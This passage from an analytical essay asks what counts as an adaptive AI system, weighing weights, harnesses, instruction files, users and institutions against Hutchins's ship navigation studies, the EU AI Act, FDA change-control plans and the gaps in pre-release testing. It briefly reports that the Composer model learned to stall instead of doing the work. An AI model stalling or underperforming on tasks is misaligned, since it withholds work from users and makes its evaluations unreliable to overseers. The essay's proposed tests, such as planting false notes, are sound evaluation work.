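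The removal test also has two weaknesses. It doesn't distinguish the harness from the electricity, so it needs a separate criterion to exclude things the system merely needs in order to run. It also fails when a lesson is stored in two places. If the next model learns to look up the test command by itself, deleting the line makes no difference, and neither does going back to the old model while keeping the line. Either removal alone would suggest that the missing part contributed nothing.

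Some changes can't be located in any single part of a system. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) studied navigation on the bridge of a US Navy ship. Near land, two sailors sight landmarks and call in the bearings, another records them, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart, which cross at the ship's position. Hutchins treats the crew, the instruments and the chart as one computing system, with abilities that no member has alone.

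During one approach to harbour, the ship lost its gyrocompass, which had supplied true directions. The crew had to fall back on a magnetic compass and work out each bearing as

$$\text{true bearing} = \text{compass heading} + \text{deviation} + \text{variation} + \text{relative bearing},$$

where deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism and variation for the gap between magnetic and true north. At first they added the numbers in no fixed order and made mistakes. Over dozens of bearings, they fell into a stable way of dividing the sum between them. Hutchins found that the team had settled on this arrangement before any member recognised it.

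The improvement lay in how each person's part fitted with the others', so nobody could have pointed to where it was stored. Some of it may also have been nonverbal. In later work, described in *Embodied Practices of Ship Navigation*, Hutchins re-examined his video recordings to see whether how navigators use their bodies helps the team cope with disturbances.

A software team can adapt in the same way. Suppose one programmer starts the database every morning, and the agent's notes say that `pytest` works. When she goes on holiday, dozens of tests fail, although nobody has changed the weights, the harness or the notes. Someone using Hutchins's approach would find the missing step by watching the team work, but someone searching the files would find only the note about `pytest`, which is no longer true.

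### Two wider boundaries

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, would draw the boundary much further out. They describe a large model as a way of using information that other people have accumulated, comparable to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, and argue against thinking of it mainly as an intelligent agent. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Likewise, an AI agent can recognize a Makefile because many programmers wrote Makefiles and explained them.

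This describes the source of pretraining data well and fits Branwen's advice to write for future models, but it fits newer training less well. Composer learned much of its skill from its own attempts at simulated tasks, and no person wrote down those attempts. Farrell and colleagues said in 2025 that current systems were very far from the human capacity to build and revise models of a changing world, but Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Both cases weaken the comparison with a library catalogue, though they don't refute the social view, since people still designed the tasks and the scoring.

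*AI as Social Technology*, a follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that companies update the most advanced language models only at long intervals because training them is so expensive, whereas they can change hidden prompts quickly and re-estimate advertising models often. Each therefore responds to society at its own speed. Composer's five-hour cycle is an exception to the long intervals, but Composer is a specialised model built on another developer's model.

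De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, propose a more specific boundary for models that help governments and other institutions make decisions. They draw it around the data product, which includes the model, the software that feeds and monitors it, the people who act on its output and the institution around them. They call this a complex adaptive system because it changes together with the thing it models. For example, when a prosecutor's office uses a score to rank cases, high-ranked cases get more attention, and their outcomes become the data for the next model.

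De Unánue and Sobrino conclude that such a system can't simply move to another organisation. Companies everywhere use the same large pretrained model, but they argue that only general patterns transfer and that each organisation still has to build its own connection between the model and its decisions. The `make test` example partly supports them, because the habit of looking for a test command transfers but the command itself doesn't. However, Echo's gains extended to users outside the company, so quite practical lessons can also transfer between organisations. Their argument is also about public institutions, where definitions of success differ more than among programmers who want their tests to pass.

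A boundary this wide is hard to test because almost anything that affects the outcome is already inside it. De Unánue and Sobrino's partial remedy is to compare a deployed system with what the organisation did before. This can show whether the whole arrangement helped, but not which part adapted.

### The case for keeping to the model

The best argument for treating the model as the system is practical. A model is a definite object that a company can copy exactly, and every copy with the same settings has the same chance of passing a given test. Nobody can copy a programming team, give each copy a different agent and compare the teams after six months.

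A model also stays fixed while people use it. Researchers can run the crossed test of model and harness only because they can put the same weights in two harnesses, and OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o relied on a saved copy of the old weights. Both would be much harder if each user's copy changed with use.

Even Clark and Chalmers grant part of this case. They consider an objection based on the "Naked Mind", their term for the abilities a person can bring to any task in any place, and they agree that this portable package is of interest in its own right. For a language model, the package is the weights. A team that switches projects loses the help of its old instruction file but keeps the model.

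The argument is strong for comparing models and for deciding who is responsible for a bad one, but it has two limits. First, a model can't do anything without some harness, so a test of "the model alone" is always a test of the model in a particular minimal harness, as the dispute over Astra's scores showed. Second, if we define the system as fixed weights, then by definition it never adapts between releases. That definition may be sensible, but it isn't evidence that nothing was learned.

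The smallest unit that contains both the experience and the change depends on the lesson. For the line in AGENTS.md, that unit is the product and the user who corrected it. For a habit that reaches the next version's weights, it has to include the retraining loop. A single boundary for every lesson would be too small for the second case or needlessly large for the first.

### What the law counts as a new system

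Legislators have had to pick a boundary anyway. In its revised 2023 definition of an AI system, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that systems vary in "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same words, defining an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act's introductory text explains adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use.

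According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the word "may" means that a system can count as AI without adapting. The guidelines add that an adapted system may give different results from before for the same inputs. Whether an agent with an instruction file has adapted in this sense depends on what counts as input. If the input is only the request, and the same request leads to `pytest` in June and `make test` in July, the product $g_t$ has adapted. But if the notes in the file are also part of the input, the inputs were different, and the model $f_\theta$ has not adapted. The guidelines don't settle which reading applies to notes that a model writes for itself.

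The Act does answer the broader question of whether the system is the model. Its introductory text states that models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own", because they need further parts, such as a user interface. The Act sets separate duties for systems and general-purpose models, and separate rules for when each has changed enough to matter.

A high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Another company that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.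 So a recruitment agent could keep adding to its notes without a new assessment if its provider had described and assessed that kind of change beforehand.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a model's life starts with the large pretraining run and includes any further training by the same company. Hundreds of Composer checkpoints could therefore legally be one model. If another company modifies the model significantly, that company becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission's rough indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

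Cursor's own figures allow a rough check. If a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5, Cursor's share was

$$\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 3$$

times the original, or nine times the threshold. At the other extreme, the change of harness that raised Astra's score so much on ARC-AGI-3 used no extra training computation. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, cite a similar objection by Hacker and Holweg. Editing particular facts in a model's weights, or adjusting its internal signals while it runs, can change its behaviour a great deal for almost no computation.

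Afdideh and colleagues propose describing changes by several properties at once, including what changes, why, and for how long. They note that added text can be temporary in a single request or lasting in a configuration that a company maintains. This approach would distinguish a correction typed in a session from the same sentence in AGENTS.md, which a measure of computation can't do.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, goes furthest in approving changes in advance. In a "predetermined change control plan", a manufacturer describes its planned software changes, how it will make and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. In effect, the FDA approves both a product and a procedure for updating it, which is close to Tan's idea that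 the loop is the thing to judge. However, Afdideh and colleagues cite audits which found that manufacturers' submissions often leave out the technical details needed to evaluate such changes.

A plan like this could also prevent only the problems its tests measure. For example, approving Cursor's release procedure in advance would not have stopped Composer from learning to stall unless one of the required tests measured how often the model did the work.

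### What a pre-release test leaves out

Most testing still applies to one version before release. Such a test measures performance with the original weights $\theta_0$, a particular harness $h_0$, few or no notes $n_0$, and testers or scripts $u_0$ in place of users. Three months later, what people rely on has become

$$P(\theta_0, h_0, n_0, u_0) \;\rightarrow\; P(\theta_0, h_t, n_t, u_t).$$

Only the weights are the same. The harness is released weekly and has changed about a dozen times, and each project has its own set of notes.

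The missing changes can have opposite effects. A better harness can make a model far more capable than its test suggested, which matters if the test was meant to rule out a dangerous ability. Notes can make a model perform worse, as ACE's did on financial filings when ACE had no correct answers to learn from. Users change as well. Tan's lesson from the car industry is that partial automation is the most dangerous kind, because people stop watching as the system gets better. Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its permission requests, and a tester who studies each request carefully would not reproduce that habit.

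De Unánue and Sobrino recommend always testing a model on data from a later period than its training data, since people will use it on later data. This catches some of the problem, but data collected before release can't show how people will respond to the model. A company could catch more of it by testing with memory files from long-running projects, repeating its safety tests whenever the harness changes substantially, and planting a few false notes to see whether the agent notices. It could also test the update process, for instance by feeding it a batch of misleading corrections and checking whether the resulting lesson reaches users.
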